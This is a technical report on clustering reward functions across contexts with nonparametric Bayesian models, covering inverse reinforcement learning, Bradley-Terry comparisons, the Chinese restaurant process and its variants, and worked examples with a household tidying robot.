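# Clustering reward functions across contexts with nonparametric Bayesian models

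## Learning rewards in many contexts

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, comparisons or other feedback, instead of specifying the goal directly. Most methods produce a reward function, which scores states or actions by how much people want them. For example, a household robot might watch one family put things away in the kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, and infer a reward function that accounts for where the mugs and towels go. When it starts work in a second home, it has no instructions, but a few mugs are already in a cupboard. It can reuse its reward function or start learning a new one, and either choice may be a mistake. With a nonparametric Bayesian model, the robot can make this choice from data, without anyone fixing the number of reward functions in advance.

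Tidying presents this difficulty. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements of household objects from 72 online workers, across 15 environments such as pantries, fridges and dressers. In fridge arrangements, real people were less consistent with themselves than two invented users who followed fixed rules, and the similarity between people varied more. Each worker arranged objects in only one environment, though, so the data show how people differ but not whether one person's habits carry over from the pantry to the dresser. Whether they do may also depend on the object. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that nearly everyone keeps some objects in the same places, while other objects move from room to room. If so, reusing what was learned in one context would be safe for the first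 kind of object and risky for the second.

### From wishes to likelihoods

The term "value learners" comes from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey worried that very capable future agents built to maximise a fixed reward signal would pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, conditional on everything the agent has observed. The agent then chooses actions by their expected value over the pool. The designer has to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. The models below do this with a likelihood, which is a formula for how probable a piece of behaviour would be if a given reward function were the true one.

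The behaviour takes place in a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step. It has a set of states s (where everything in the home is), a set of actions a (put the mug by the kettle), the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. The quantity Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

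Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function R from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts with R and looks for a good policy. Researchers usually keep the inference manageable by writing R as a weighted sum of features, such as "mug near kettle" or "mug behind a door", so that they only have to learn a short list of weights.

The usual reason for transferring a reward function instead of a policy to a new home is that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Arora and Doshi (2018) give this reason in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and trace it to Stuart Russell. For example, the policy "three steps left, then open the door" fails in a kitchen with a different floor plan, but a reward for keeping mugs near the kettle still makes sense there if the new household agrees.

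A context is any setting in which a single reward function is assumed to hold. It can be a person, a task, a place, a period or one demonstration. The modeller must choose this unit carefully, because no method can discover differences in reward within a context. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim use the trajectory, which is one recorded sequence of states and actions. They point out that even one agent's reward function may change with the situation, so a family's kitchen and bedroom might be better treated as separate contexts.

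For observed behaviour, their likelihood is the softmax model:

P(a | s) = exp(η Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

Here Q* is the optimal value under the candidate reward function, and η (eta) is a confidence parameter for how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose there are two places for a mug and the better one is worth 1 more. The person chooses at random when η = 0, chooses the better place 73% of the time when η = 1, and chooses it over 99% of the time when η = 5. The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities over its steps.

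The formula is convenient, but it is an assumption about how people err. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use it in one of their two models but call it "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their second model instead places a prior directly on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one.

Sometimes the data are comparisons instead of actions. The Bradley-Terry model covers these:

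P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

A and B are two options (two arrangements of a shelf, two answers from a chatbot) and r is the reward function. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form as the softmax with only two choices, η set to 1 and r in place of Q*. One derivation, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses, assumes that a person perceives each reward with random noise and picks the option whose reward looks larger. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) affects the probability. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) notes that comparisons therefore give little information about the scale of anyone's rewards, and the learned scales can differ a great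 deal from user to user.

### Four ways to use data from many contexts

A learner with data from many contexts can fit one reward function to all the data, fit one to each context independently, fit one to each context under a shared prior, or cluster the contexts and fit one per cluster.

Pooling everyone's data is the simplest approach, but it can fail with only two people. Suppose Ana gives a mug a reward of 2 by the kettle, 0.5 in the drawer and −2 in the high cupboard, while Ben's rewards are −2, 0.5 and 2. Both answer the same number of comparisons for every pair of places. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana picks the kettle over the drawer 82% of the time and Ben does so 8% of the time, so the kettle is chosen in 45% of the pooled comparisons. Between the kettle and the cupboard, the pooled choices split 50/50. The reward function that reproduces these percentages gives the kettle and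 cupboard 0 and the drawer 0.21. A robot that acts on it puts every mug in the drawer in both homes, although neither person likes the drawer best.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Bradley-Terry learning from people who disagree can behave like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for trading one person's wishes against another's. Ana and Ben have no need for such a trade because they live in separate homes. If they shared a kitchen, the drawer might be a decent compromise. Benchmark builders sometimes pool people's answers on purpose. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses annotators who often disagree about where an object may go, and builds "a single consistent user" from the most frequent answer for each object. This is a reasonable way to get a clean test, but the resulting user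 need not resemble any of the annotators. In the simulated control tasks of Poddar and colleagues, policies trained on a pooled reward failed the task by the standards of every group of users.

Fitting each context separately avoids the compromise but wastes evidence. Suppose a third person, Carla, wants exactly what Ana wants, and each of them has answered five comparisons. All ten answers are evidence about one reward function, but separate learning estimates it twice, from five answers each time. With twenty households like Ana's, the robot would have a hundred relevant answers and still use only five for each estimate. Choi and Kim make this objection to treating each trajectory as its own problem, since a single trajectory may contain too little information to determine a reward function.

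Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf take a middle course with Bayesian multitask IRL. Each context has its own reward function, but all of them are drawn from a common distribution, which the model also learns from the demonstrations. If mugs were kept near the kettle in ten homes, the robot's prior for the eleventh would favour the same place, and the new household's behaviour would update that prior. They tested the model on randomly generated decision problems with a single 50-step demonstration per task. As the number of tasks rose, the shared-prior model's advantage grew, while their older model, which assumed one reward function for all tasks, slowly got worse. The tasks came from the kind of hierarchy the model assumes, which favoured it.

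A shared prior helps less when people fall into distinct groups. If half the homes are like Ana's and half like Ben's, a prior with a single peak, such as a normal distribution, is centered between the two, on preferences that no household has. The prior also doesn't capture the fact that Carla's home and Ana's are the same case, so Ana's answers help Carla only through what they show about the population as a whole.

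Clustering gives each context m a label c(m). Contexts with the same label form a reward cluster and share one reward function. *MiCRo* (2025) does something similar for comparisons, using a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation. For behaviour, Choi and Kim describe earlier work by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who combined IRL with expectation maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the rewards. The user has to specify the number of clusters, which is awkward when nobody knows how many kinds of household a robot will encounter. Choi and Kim removed this requirement by using a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over discrete distributions with infinitely many possible components. It implies a rule for assigning contexts to clusters, the Chinese restaurant process, which always leaves some probability for a new cluster.

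Clustering helps because choosing between known reward functions takes less data than learning one from nothing. Two or three placements may be enough to tell Ana's wishes from Ben's, though they could never establish a score for every surface in the house. When Choi and Kim gave their algorithms very few trajectories per agent in a small gridworld, the clusters were poor and the learned rewards were about as bad as those from separate learning. The advantage appeared only as the data grew. Clustering also assumes that all contexts in a cluster share exactly the same reward function. If wishes change gradually from one context to the next, a reward function that varies smoothly with the context may describe them better.

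### Measuring the mistakes

A learner that clusters contexts can make two kinds of mistake. One is a wrong merge, where it assigns a context to an existing cluster that has a different reward function. For example, the robot groups Ben's home with Ana's and puts his mugs by the kettle. The other is a needless split, where it creates a new cluster for a context whose reward function it already knows. This happens if the robot puts Carla's home in a new cluster and has to relearn everything Ana taught it.

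Researchers often measure the cost to the people concerned by the expected value difference (EVD), the value lost when an agent acts on the inferred reward function and the true one keeps the score:

EVD = |V*(r_true) − V^π(r_true)|, where π is the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward function.

Ana loses 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per mug when the robot follows the pooled reward and puts the mug in the drawer. Ben loses 2 − (−2) = 4 per mug for as long as the robot keeps the wrong merge. After a needless split, the robot has to learn Carla's preferences from scratch. If it tries the three places at random, it loses about 1.8 per mug on average, and the loss shrinks as it learns.

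Comparing the reward functions directly would be simpler but misleading, as Arora and Doshi explain. Doubling all of Ana's scores doesn't change where the robot puts the mugs, while a small error in the scores of two nearly equal options can change what it does. EVD requires knowing the true reward function, which in practice limits it to simulations and other controlled tests.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the recovered clusters match the true ones. It counts the pairs of contexts that both clusterings group together, then corrects for chance: (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected). A perfect match scores 1, and chance level is 0. With four homes, two like Ana's and two like Ben's, the ARI is 1 if the robot recovers both pairs and 0 if it groups all four together. Splitting one pair gives 0.57, and grouping one home like Ben's with the two like Ana's gives 0. With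 so few homes, a single error changes the score a lot.

A high ARI means little without a fair baseline. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) mixed twenty demonstrations from two simulated experts on a 10 × 10 grid, one drawn to red objects and the other to blue. Their clustering method reached an ARI of 1.000, against 0.000 for a method that fits one reward function to everybody. But a method with only one cluster scores 0 by construction, as they acknowledge. The single-reward method had a slightly lower error in the reward weights (1.194 against 1.355), though they compute this error differently for the two methods. With three experts, their sampler found the right number of clusters but reached an ARI of only 0.58, so it put many demonstrations in the wrong cluster.

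ARI and EVD can also disagree. A fourth person who likes the kettle only slightly better than the drawer has a different reward function from Ana's, so clustering the two together lowers ARI, but the mugs still go to the right place and the EVD for mugs is 0. If there are fifty homes like Ana's and fifty like Ben's, and one of Ben's kind is clustered with Ana's, ARI is still 0.96, but that household loses 4 on every mug.

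## The Chinese restaurant process as a prior over reward clusters

Before anyone in a new home has put a mug away, the robot has only its earlier homes to go on. The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) turns that experience into a starting probability for each known reward cluster, and another for a cluster the robot has never met. If the robot has sorted n contexts into clusters, and cluster k has n_k members, the next context

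- joins cluster k with probability n_k / (n + α), and
- opens a new cluster with probability α / (n + α).

The concentration parameter α is a positive number that controls how likely a context is to start a new cluster. The process gets its name from picturing contexts as customers and clusters as tables in a restaurant with unlimited tables. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, credit the metaphor to Pitman and Dubins, who were thinking of the huge Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. The psychologist John Anderson independently arrived at the same distribution in 1991, in a model of how people form categories.

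Suppose α = 1. Ana's home comes first and opens a cluster. Ben's home then joins hers or opens its own, each with probability 1/2. Suppose it opens its own. Carla's home joins Ana's cluster, joins Ben's or opens a new one, each with probability 1/3. If it joins Ana's, the probabilities for the fourth home, Dev's, are 2/4 for Ana's cluster, 1/4 for Ben's and 1/4 for a new one. If Dev's home also joins Ana's, the probabilities for the fifth home, Elif's, are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, in the same order. If Elif's home joins Ben's, the clusters have three and two members, and the probabilities for a sixth home are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With α = 5, the sixth home's probabilities would be 3/10, 2/10 and 5/10.

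These numbers are only the prior, so they don't depend on what the new household does. The robot multiplies each one by how well the corresponding reward function predicts the household's behaviour.

### How many clusters to expect

The context that arrives after i others opens a new cluster with probability α / (α + i), however the earlier ones are grouped. The expected number of clusters among n contexts is therefore the sum of these probabilities:

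E[K] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + n − 1).

With α = 1 and ten contexts this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. Some other values:

| α | 10 contexts | 20 contexts | 100 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 15.7 |

The expected number of clusters grows logarithmically with the number of contexts, n. With α = 1, going from 10 homes to 100 adds about 2.3 clusters, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 2.3. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation α log(1 + n/α), which is 8.0 for α = 5 and n = 20, close to the exact 8.5. The shorter formula α log n, which Gershman and Blei use, gives 15 in the same case and is reliable only when n is vastly larger than α.

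These are averages, and the prior spreads probability more widely than they may suggest. For ten homes and α = 1, it gives a 10% chance that all ten share one reward function and about a 9% chance that there are five or more distinct reward functions.

A low α makes wrong merges more likely, and a high α makes needless splits more likely. Gershman and Blei suggest giving α its own prior and inferring it along with the other unknowns. Zhang and colleagues, whose method searches for good molecules and fusion reactor designs, start with a small α and raise it as observations accumulate, so that sparse early data don't break up into many clusters.

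### The population behind the rule

The CRP follows from a model of the homes the robot might visit. The model assumes an infinite list of reward functions, each with a share of those homes. A few shares are large and the rest are tiny. Each home's reward function is drawn at random from the list according to these shares. The robot knows neither the reward functions nor their shares, so it needs a prior over both, and the Dirichlet process provides one.

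A Dirichlet process has two ingredients, the concentration parameter α and a base distribution G₀. The stick-breaking construction, which Sethuraman published in 1994, shows how they produce a population. Start with a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction v₁, and the piece is the share of the first reward function. Break a fraction v₂ off what remains, and that is the share of the second, and so on without end:

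v_k ~ Beta(1, α), π_k = v_k (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − v_{k−1}), θ_k ~ G₀.

π_k is the share of the kth reward function θ_k, which is drawn from the base distribution independently of the shares. With α = 1, the expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With α = 5, they start at 1/6 and shrink much more slowly.

If the robot averages over everything it doesn't know about the shares, it gets the restaurant rule. Textbook proofs rely on measure theory, but *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process* (Miller, 2018) uses ordinary integrals and sums. Miller first averages over the break points to get the probability of each way of labelling the contexts, then adds up the probabilities of all labellings that produce the same grouping. He also sketches how to get from the restaurant rule back to stick-breaking. The long-run fraction of new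 customers who sit at the first table is random, with the same Beta(1, α) distribution as the first piece of the stick. For α = 1 that distribution is flat, so when the robot has seen only Ana's home, it treats every share for her cluster between 0 and 100% as equally likely.

Ferguson's original definition of 1973 describes the same object without a stick. Divide all possible reward functions into a finite number of groups, A₁ to A_r. The population shares of these groups must then follow an ordinary Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1:

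(G(A₁), …, G(A_r)) ~ Dirichlet(αG₀(A₁), …, αG₀(A_r)).

Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to reward functions that favour the kettle and those that don't. The share of homes favouring the kettle then averages 50% for any α, but its standard deviation is 35 percentage points when α = 1 and only 5 when α = 100. Most homes are therefore likely to agree when α is low, with either preference equally likely to be the common one, while a high α makes the population likely to be about as varied as the base distribution.

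A third derivation starts from a mixture with a fixed number of clusters, K. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2017) gives the cluster shares a Dirichlet(α/K, …, α/K) prior and lets K go to infinity. With K fixed, the next context joins cluster k with probability (n_k + α/K) / (n + α). As K grows, this probability approaches n_k / (n + α) for a cluster that already has members. Each empty cluster's probability approaches zero, but their combined probability approaches α / (n + α). In the example with clusters of three and two homes and α = 1, the empty clusters have a combined probability of 13.3% when K = 10, compared with 16.7% in the limit. With K = 1,000 the difference is negligible, so software often uses a large finite K.

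"Nonparametric" means that the number of parameters is not fixed in advance. The word is slightly misleading, since the model does have parameters, in principle infinitely many. Six homes can use at most six reward functions, and a seventh home can always add another. The modeller still has to choose the base distribution and either α or a prior for it.

### Rewards the robot has not met

The restaurant rule says how likely a new cluster is, and the base distribution says what its reward function might be. Blackwell and MacQueen combined the two in 1973. In the notation of Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, adapted slightly, the reward function of the next context is distributed as

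Σ_k n_k/(n + α) · δ(θ_k) + α/(n + α) · G₀,

where δ(θ_k) means "exactly the reward function θ_k". So the next household either wants precisely what an earlier one wanted, or its wishes are a fresh draw from G₀.

A common choice for G₀ is a normal distribution over each feature weight. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, Ana's score of 2 for the kettle is typical, but a score of 20 is practically impossible. If G₀ gives zero probability to a set of reward functions, such as all those that favour the high cupboard, no amount of data will produce a cluster with one of them, so the robot will keep misreading Ben.

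The fresh draw also doesn't depend on what the existing clusters have in common. Suppose the robot has found ten clusters, and people dislike wet towels on the bed in all of them. The prior for an eleventh cluster is still G₀, under which people may be equally likely to like or dislike wet towels there. With the shared prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, the robot would have learned the pattern. A modeller can get the same benefit here by giving G₀ unknown parameters, such as the average weight for wet towels, and learning them from all the clusters together.

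When G₀ is continuous, two clusters never have exactly the same reward function, but the prior allows their reward functions to be so similar that the robot would behave the same way under both.

### The order of the homes

The restaurant rule seats contexts one at a time, but their order doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. An example is the grouping above, with Ana, Carla and Dev in one cluster, Ben and Elif in the other, and α still equal to 1.

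If the homes arrive in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Elif, the probability of this grouping is

1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 2/120 = 1/60.

If the robot visits Ben, Elif, Ana, Carla, Dev, it is

1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 2/120 = 1/60.

The denominators are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in any order, because they only count arrivals. The numerators change places, but each cluster always contributes one α for its first member, then 1 for its second, 2 for its third, and so on. In general, a grouping of n contexts into K clusters has probability

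α^K × Π_k (n_k − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)],

a formula that Miller credits to Antoniak (1974). It contains only the number of clusters and their sizes. This property is exchangeability, and it is convenient because an algorithm can treat any context as if it had arrived last and reconsider its cluster.

Franklin and Frank (2018), in *Compositional clustering in task structure learning*, use the CRP to group contexts that share a reward function. They caution that the order of the contexts doesn't affect exact inference but can affect the results of the approximate algorithms used in practice. Exchangeability also assumes that a home visited in March and one visited in September are interchangeable, which fails if people's wishes change in between.

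### Why large clusters attract new members

A cluster with nine members is nine times as likely to get the next context as a cluster with one. Teh and colleagues call this a positive reinforcement effect. It comes from the robot's uncertainty about how common each cluster is, not from people copying each other. In the stick-breaking picture, the shares are fixed from the start and every home draws its cluster independently. The robot doesn't know the shares, so each home like Ana's is evidence that her kind is common. Similarly, a pollster who has met nine supporters of one party and one of another would think the next person more likely to support the first.

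The counts are a good guide only if the homes the robot has visited resemble the homes it will visit. If the first ten were all in the same retirement village, the prior will strongly favor clusters learned from retirees even when the robot moves to student flats. Households with rare wishes are at a disadvantage even when the sample is representative. After nine homes like Ana's and one like Ben's, with α = 1, the prior gives another home like Ben's a 9% probability of belonging to Ben's cluster and an 82% probability of belonging to Ana's.

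The choice of context determines what counts as one member of a cluster. Franklin and Frank point out that their prior favours reward functions that are popular across contexts, however much experience the agent has had in each. If each home is a context, a home where the robot watched 500 tasks counts once, as does a home where it watched five. But if each recorded trajectory is a context, as in Choi and Kim's model, the first home counts a hundred times as much as the second. Its residents' wishes would then dominate the robot's expectations about people it hasn't observed.

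### Four variants

The plain CRP has another odd feature. After ten homes with α = 1, the chance of a new cluster is 1/11, whether the ten homes fell into one cluster or ten. A robot that has met ten kinds of household in ten visits should surely expect an eleventh kind more than a robot that has met only one. The Pitman-Yor process allows for this with a discount d, which is at least 0 and below 1. With K clusters so far, the next context

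- joins cluster k with probability (n_k − d) / (n + α), and
- opens a new cluster with probability (α + dK) / (n + α).

The process subtracts d from the weight of each existing cluster and adds it to the weight of a new one. With d = 0.5 and α = 1, the chance of a new cluster after ten homes is 14% if those homes share one cluster and 55% if each has its own. Compared with the plain CRP, which is the case d = 0, the expected number of clusters rises from 2.9 to 5.4 for ten homes and from 5.2 to about 21 for a hundred. This number grows as a power of n instead of logarithmically, which suits a population with a few large groups and many rare ones. The grouping is still exchangeable.

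The original paper, *The two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet distribution derived from a stable subordinator* (Pitman and Yor, 1997), uses α for the discount and θ for the concentration, whereas this report uses d and α. *The Poisson-Dirichlet distribution* (Handa, 2012) gives the stick-breaking version. In this report's notation, the ith fraction comes from Beta(1 − d, α + di), so later breaks tend to take smaller fractions and leave more of the stick for rare clusters. Power-law cluster sizes require a discount above 0. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the plain CRP, but its expected shares shrink by a constant factor from one piece of the stick to the next.

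The hierarchical Dirichlet process drops the assumption that all contexts come from one common pool. If each room is a context, rooms come grouped by person, and Ana's rooms probably resemble each other more than they resemble Ben's. Giving each person a separate Dirichlet process with a continuous base distribution would respect the grouping, but then no two people could ever share a reward function, because two draws from a continuous distribution never coincide. Teh and colleagues solved this by making the common base distribution itself a draw from a Dirichlet process:

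G₀ ~ DP(γ, H), G_j ~ DP(α, G₀) for each person j.

G₀ is now a random list of reward functions drawn from H, and each person's distribution G_j uses the same list with different shares. The seating rule becomes a "Chinese restaurant franchise", in which each person has a restaurant and each table serves one reward function from a menu common to all the restaurants. A new room in person j's home joins table t with probability n_jt / (n_j + α), where n_jt is the number of rooms at that table and n_j is the number of that person's rooms so far. The room starts a new table with probability α / (n_j + α). A new table serves reward function k with probability m_k / (m + γ), where m_k is the number of tables already serving it across the franchise and m is the total number of tables, and it serves a new one with probability γ / (m + γ).

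Suppose Ana wants things in view in three rooms and out of sight in one, while Ben wants them out of sight in both of his rooms. Each reward function has one table per person who uses it, and α = γ = 1. For Ana's next room, the prior is 65% in view, 30% out of sight and 5% a new reward function. For Ben's, it is 8%, 83% and 8%. A plain CRP over the same six rooms would give both of them 43%, 43% and 14%. The franchise also limits how much one heavily observed household can influence the others, because the menu probabilities depend on the number of tables rather than the number of rooms.

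Sometimes the robot knows in advance that certain contexts are alike, say because two households both have toddlers. Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, use such information by linking contexts to each other instead of to clusters. Context i links to context j with probability proportional to f(distance between i and j), and to itself with probability proportional to α. Contexts connected by a chain of links form a cluster. The function f decreases with distance, for example exponentially or by dropping to zero beyond a cutoff. If f is 1 for every earlier context and 0 for every later one, the model reduces to the plain CRP, in which the probability of joining a cluster is proportional to its size.

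Suppose Ana's cluster has two homes, each at distance 3 from a new one, and Ben's has one home at distance 1. With f(x) = exp(−x), α = 1 and links only to earlier homes, the new home joins Ana's cluster with probability 7%, joins Ben's with probability 25% and starts its own with probability 68%. The plain CRP would give 50%, 25% and 25%. The decay gives distant homes less weight, which also makes new clusters more likely, so the modeller has to set α and f together.

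This variant is generally not exchangeable. Removing a context also usually changes the prior for the others, which doesn't happen in the CRP. Blei and Frazier defend this second difference with the example of a social network, where two people are more likely to share preferences if they have a friend in common, even when nobody has observed the friend's preferences. The difference makes computation harder when observations are missing. Blei and Frazier's experiments were on text, where dropping exchangeability could improve the fit to sequential data. The experiments don't show which distances would predict that two households want the same things.

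The last variant is for contexts that follow each other in time. Suppose the robot treats each hour in Ana's home as a context. On most days she wants mugs by the kettle, but when guests come she wants the counters clear. The plain CRP ignores which cluster the previous hour belonged to. A hidden Markov model makes the next cluster depend on the current one. The hierarchical Dirichlet process extends this model to an unlimited number of clusters by treating each current cluster as a restaurant with its own distribution over the next cluster.

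Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, found that this basic version switches too fast. They wanted to work out who was speaking when in recorded meetings, without knowing the number of speakers, and the model kept inventing redundant speakers and jumping between them. Their "sticky" version adds a bonus κ (kappa) for staying put. If β_k is the overall share of cluster k, the distribution over what follows cluster j is

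π_j ~ DP(α + κ, (αβ + κδ_j) / (α + κ)),

where δ_j puts all its probability on cluster j. The expected probability of staying in cluster j is therefore (αβ_j + κ) / (α + κ), and that of moving to another cluster k is αβ_k / (α + κ). If "guests" has an overall share of 0.3 and α = 1, the expected chance that one hour with guests follows another is 30% when κ = 0 and 93% when κ = 9. At those fixed rates, a visit would last 1.4 hours on average in the first case and about 14 in the second.

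*Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) uses the sticky prior for agents whose surroundings change abruptly, such as a drone in shifting weather. Its hidden contexts determine how the world responds to actions and are unrelated to what people want. In practice, the paper caps the number of contexts at a chosen K. If κ were too large, a household robot would keep tidying mugs back onto the counter long after the guests had arrived. Fox and colleagues infer the degree of stickiness from the data rather than fixing it by hand.

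## Deciding whether a new context fits a known cluster

After the robot has watched a new household for a while, it can update the starting probabilities from the restaurant rule. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each one by the likelihood of what it has seen. If D is the new household's behaviour and θ_k is the reward function of cluster k, then

P(cluster k | D) ∝ n_k × p(D | θ_k)

P(new cluster | D) ∝ α × ∫ p(D | θ) dG₀(θ).

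The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot computes the right-hand side for every option and divides by the total, which cancels the denominator n + α from the restaurant rule. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) gives this rule as one step of an algorithm that repeatedly reassigns items to clusters. Because the model is exchangeable, the rule also works for a context that has just arrived. The rule treats the reward functions of the known clusters as fixed, although they come from a sampler and are uncertain.

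A known cluster has a reward function that gives a specific prediction of the household's behaviour. A new cluster has no reward function yet, so the robot averages the likelihood over all the reward functions that the base distribution G₀ allows. That average is usually modest because G₀ covers many reward functions that predict different behaviours. A reward function that gives one behaviour a high probability must give others a low one, since the probabilities of all possible behaviours add up to 1.

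Suppose the robot sees one choice for each of five kinds of object, and each matches the choice that members of a known cluster make 90% of the time. The known cluster's likelihood is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If a new cluster's rate for each kind of object is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, its average likelihood is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. Some new reward functions would fit better than the known cluster, but the robot had no reason beforehand to expect those in particular.

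### A worked example

Suppose the robot has identified two clusters and α = 1. Cluster A has six homes, whose residents leave things on the counter (option X) with probability 0.9. Cluster B has three homes, where the probability is 0.2. For a new cluster, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Farah, who lives in the tenth home, leaves things on the counter half the time.

After four choices, two of them for the counter, the likelihoods are

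- cluster A: 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081
- cluster B: 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.0256
- new cluster: the average of p²(1 − p)² over all p from 0 to 1, which is 1/30 = 0.0333.

Multiplying by 6, 3 and 1 gives 0.0486, 0.0768 and 0.0333. The total is 0.1587, so the probability of a new cluster is 0.0333/0.1587, or 21%. The same calculation for other numbers of choices, always split evenly, gives:

| Choices seen | Cluster A | Cluster B | New cluster |
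|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| 4 | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| 10 | 5% | 44% | 51% |
| 20 | under 1% | 11% | 89% |

The new cluster fits best of the three from the second choice on, but it takes ten choices to become the most likely option. Until then, the known clusters' size keeps one of them more probable. A robot that decides too early will wrongly merge Farah into cluster A or B, depending on the timing. Smaller differences from a known cluster take longer to detect. For someone who uses the counter 30% of the time, it takes about 120 choices before a new cluster is more likely than not, although merging that person with cluster B also does less harm.

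An early merge can also distort the cluster. Suppose the robot's estimate for cluster B is based on 60 choices, 12 of them for the counter. If the robot assigns Farah to B after four choices and then adds all twenty of hers, ten of them for the counter, the cluster's rate of counter choices rises from 20% to 27.5%. The next person who splits twenty choices evenly will then have a 39% probability of belonging to a new cluster, compared with 89% before. So the robot should treat an early assignment as provisional and store the new household's data separately so that it can move the data later.

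Raising α to 5 would increase the probability of "new" after Farah's four choices to 57%, but that probability would start at 36% for everyone, including people who do belong to cluster A. Changing α also doesn't help when different reward functions produce similar behaviour. With three simulated experts, Katupilla and Lakshminath found that values of α from 5 to 15 made no difference to a poor clustering. On another grid, their sampler briefly separated all three experts, then kept merging the one drawn to blue objects with the one drawn to black objects because the two experts' paths overlapped too much. Evidence about rewards can also accumulate slowly. In Franklin and Frank's grid worlds, an agent's first action in a new context gave it only about 0.07 bits of information about the rewards.

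The probability of "new" also depends on the base distribution, G₀. Suppose the robot uses the Bradley-Terry formula, and G₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 over the difference in reward between the counter and the cupboard. After Farah's four choices, the probability of "new" is 19% if the standard deviation is 2, close to the 21% above, but only 3% if it is 20. Under the wider G₀, nearly everyone in a new cluster would choose the same place almost every time, so Farah's mixed choices are evidence against a new cluster. A modeller who picks a very wide base distribution to avoid prejudging people's wishes may therefore make wrong merges more likely.

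The average has an exact formula in this example, but generally not in IRL, where computing the likelihood of even one reward function means solving a decision problem. One shortcut is to average over a few random draws from G₀. Neal warns that this can be quite inaccurate, since the reward functions that fit the data may occupy a small part of G₀ that all the draws miss. After Farah's twenty choices, the correct probability of "new" is 89%, but with a single draw the robot would put it at 0.1% if the draw were a rate of 10%, and at 97% if it were 50%. Katupilla and Lakshminath's formula also scores a new cluster by a single new set of weights, though they base their sampler on an algorithm that Neal designed to use random draws without this error.

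### Choi and Kim's transfer step

Choi and Kim apply the same reasoning to a new trajectory after their algorithm has clustered n earlier ones. They reuse the earlier results because starting again with n + 1 trajectories would be wasteful. Given one clustering, their prior for the new trajectory's reward function r is Blackwell and MacQueen's formula, which mixes the known reward functions r_k with a new draw from G₀. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Wilson, Fern and colleagues study agents that learn from their own rewards, and similarly use the distribution learned from earlier decision problems as the prior for the next one.

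The sampler produces N plausible clusterings instead of one, so Choi and Kim average over them. They then weight each reward function by how well it predicts the new trajectory, X_new. To avoid another round of sampling, they replace the whole base distribution with a single reward function r̂, the most probable one given G₀ and the new trajectory alone. The posterior mean then has a closed form:

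E[r | X_new] ≈ (1/Z) · [α p(X_new | r̂) r̂ + (1/N) Σ_s Σ_k n_k^(s) p(X_new | r_k^(s)) r_k^(s)].

Here s indexes the sampled clusterings, and Z is the sum of all the weights. The robot has to fit one reward function to the new trajectory and compute a likelihood for each stored one, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole inference.

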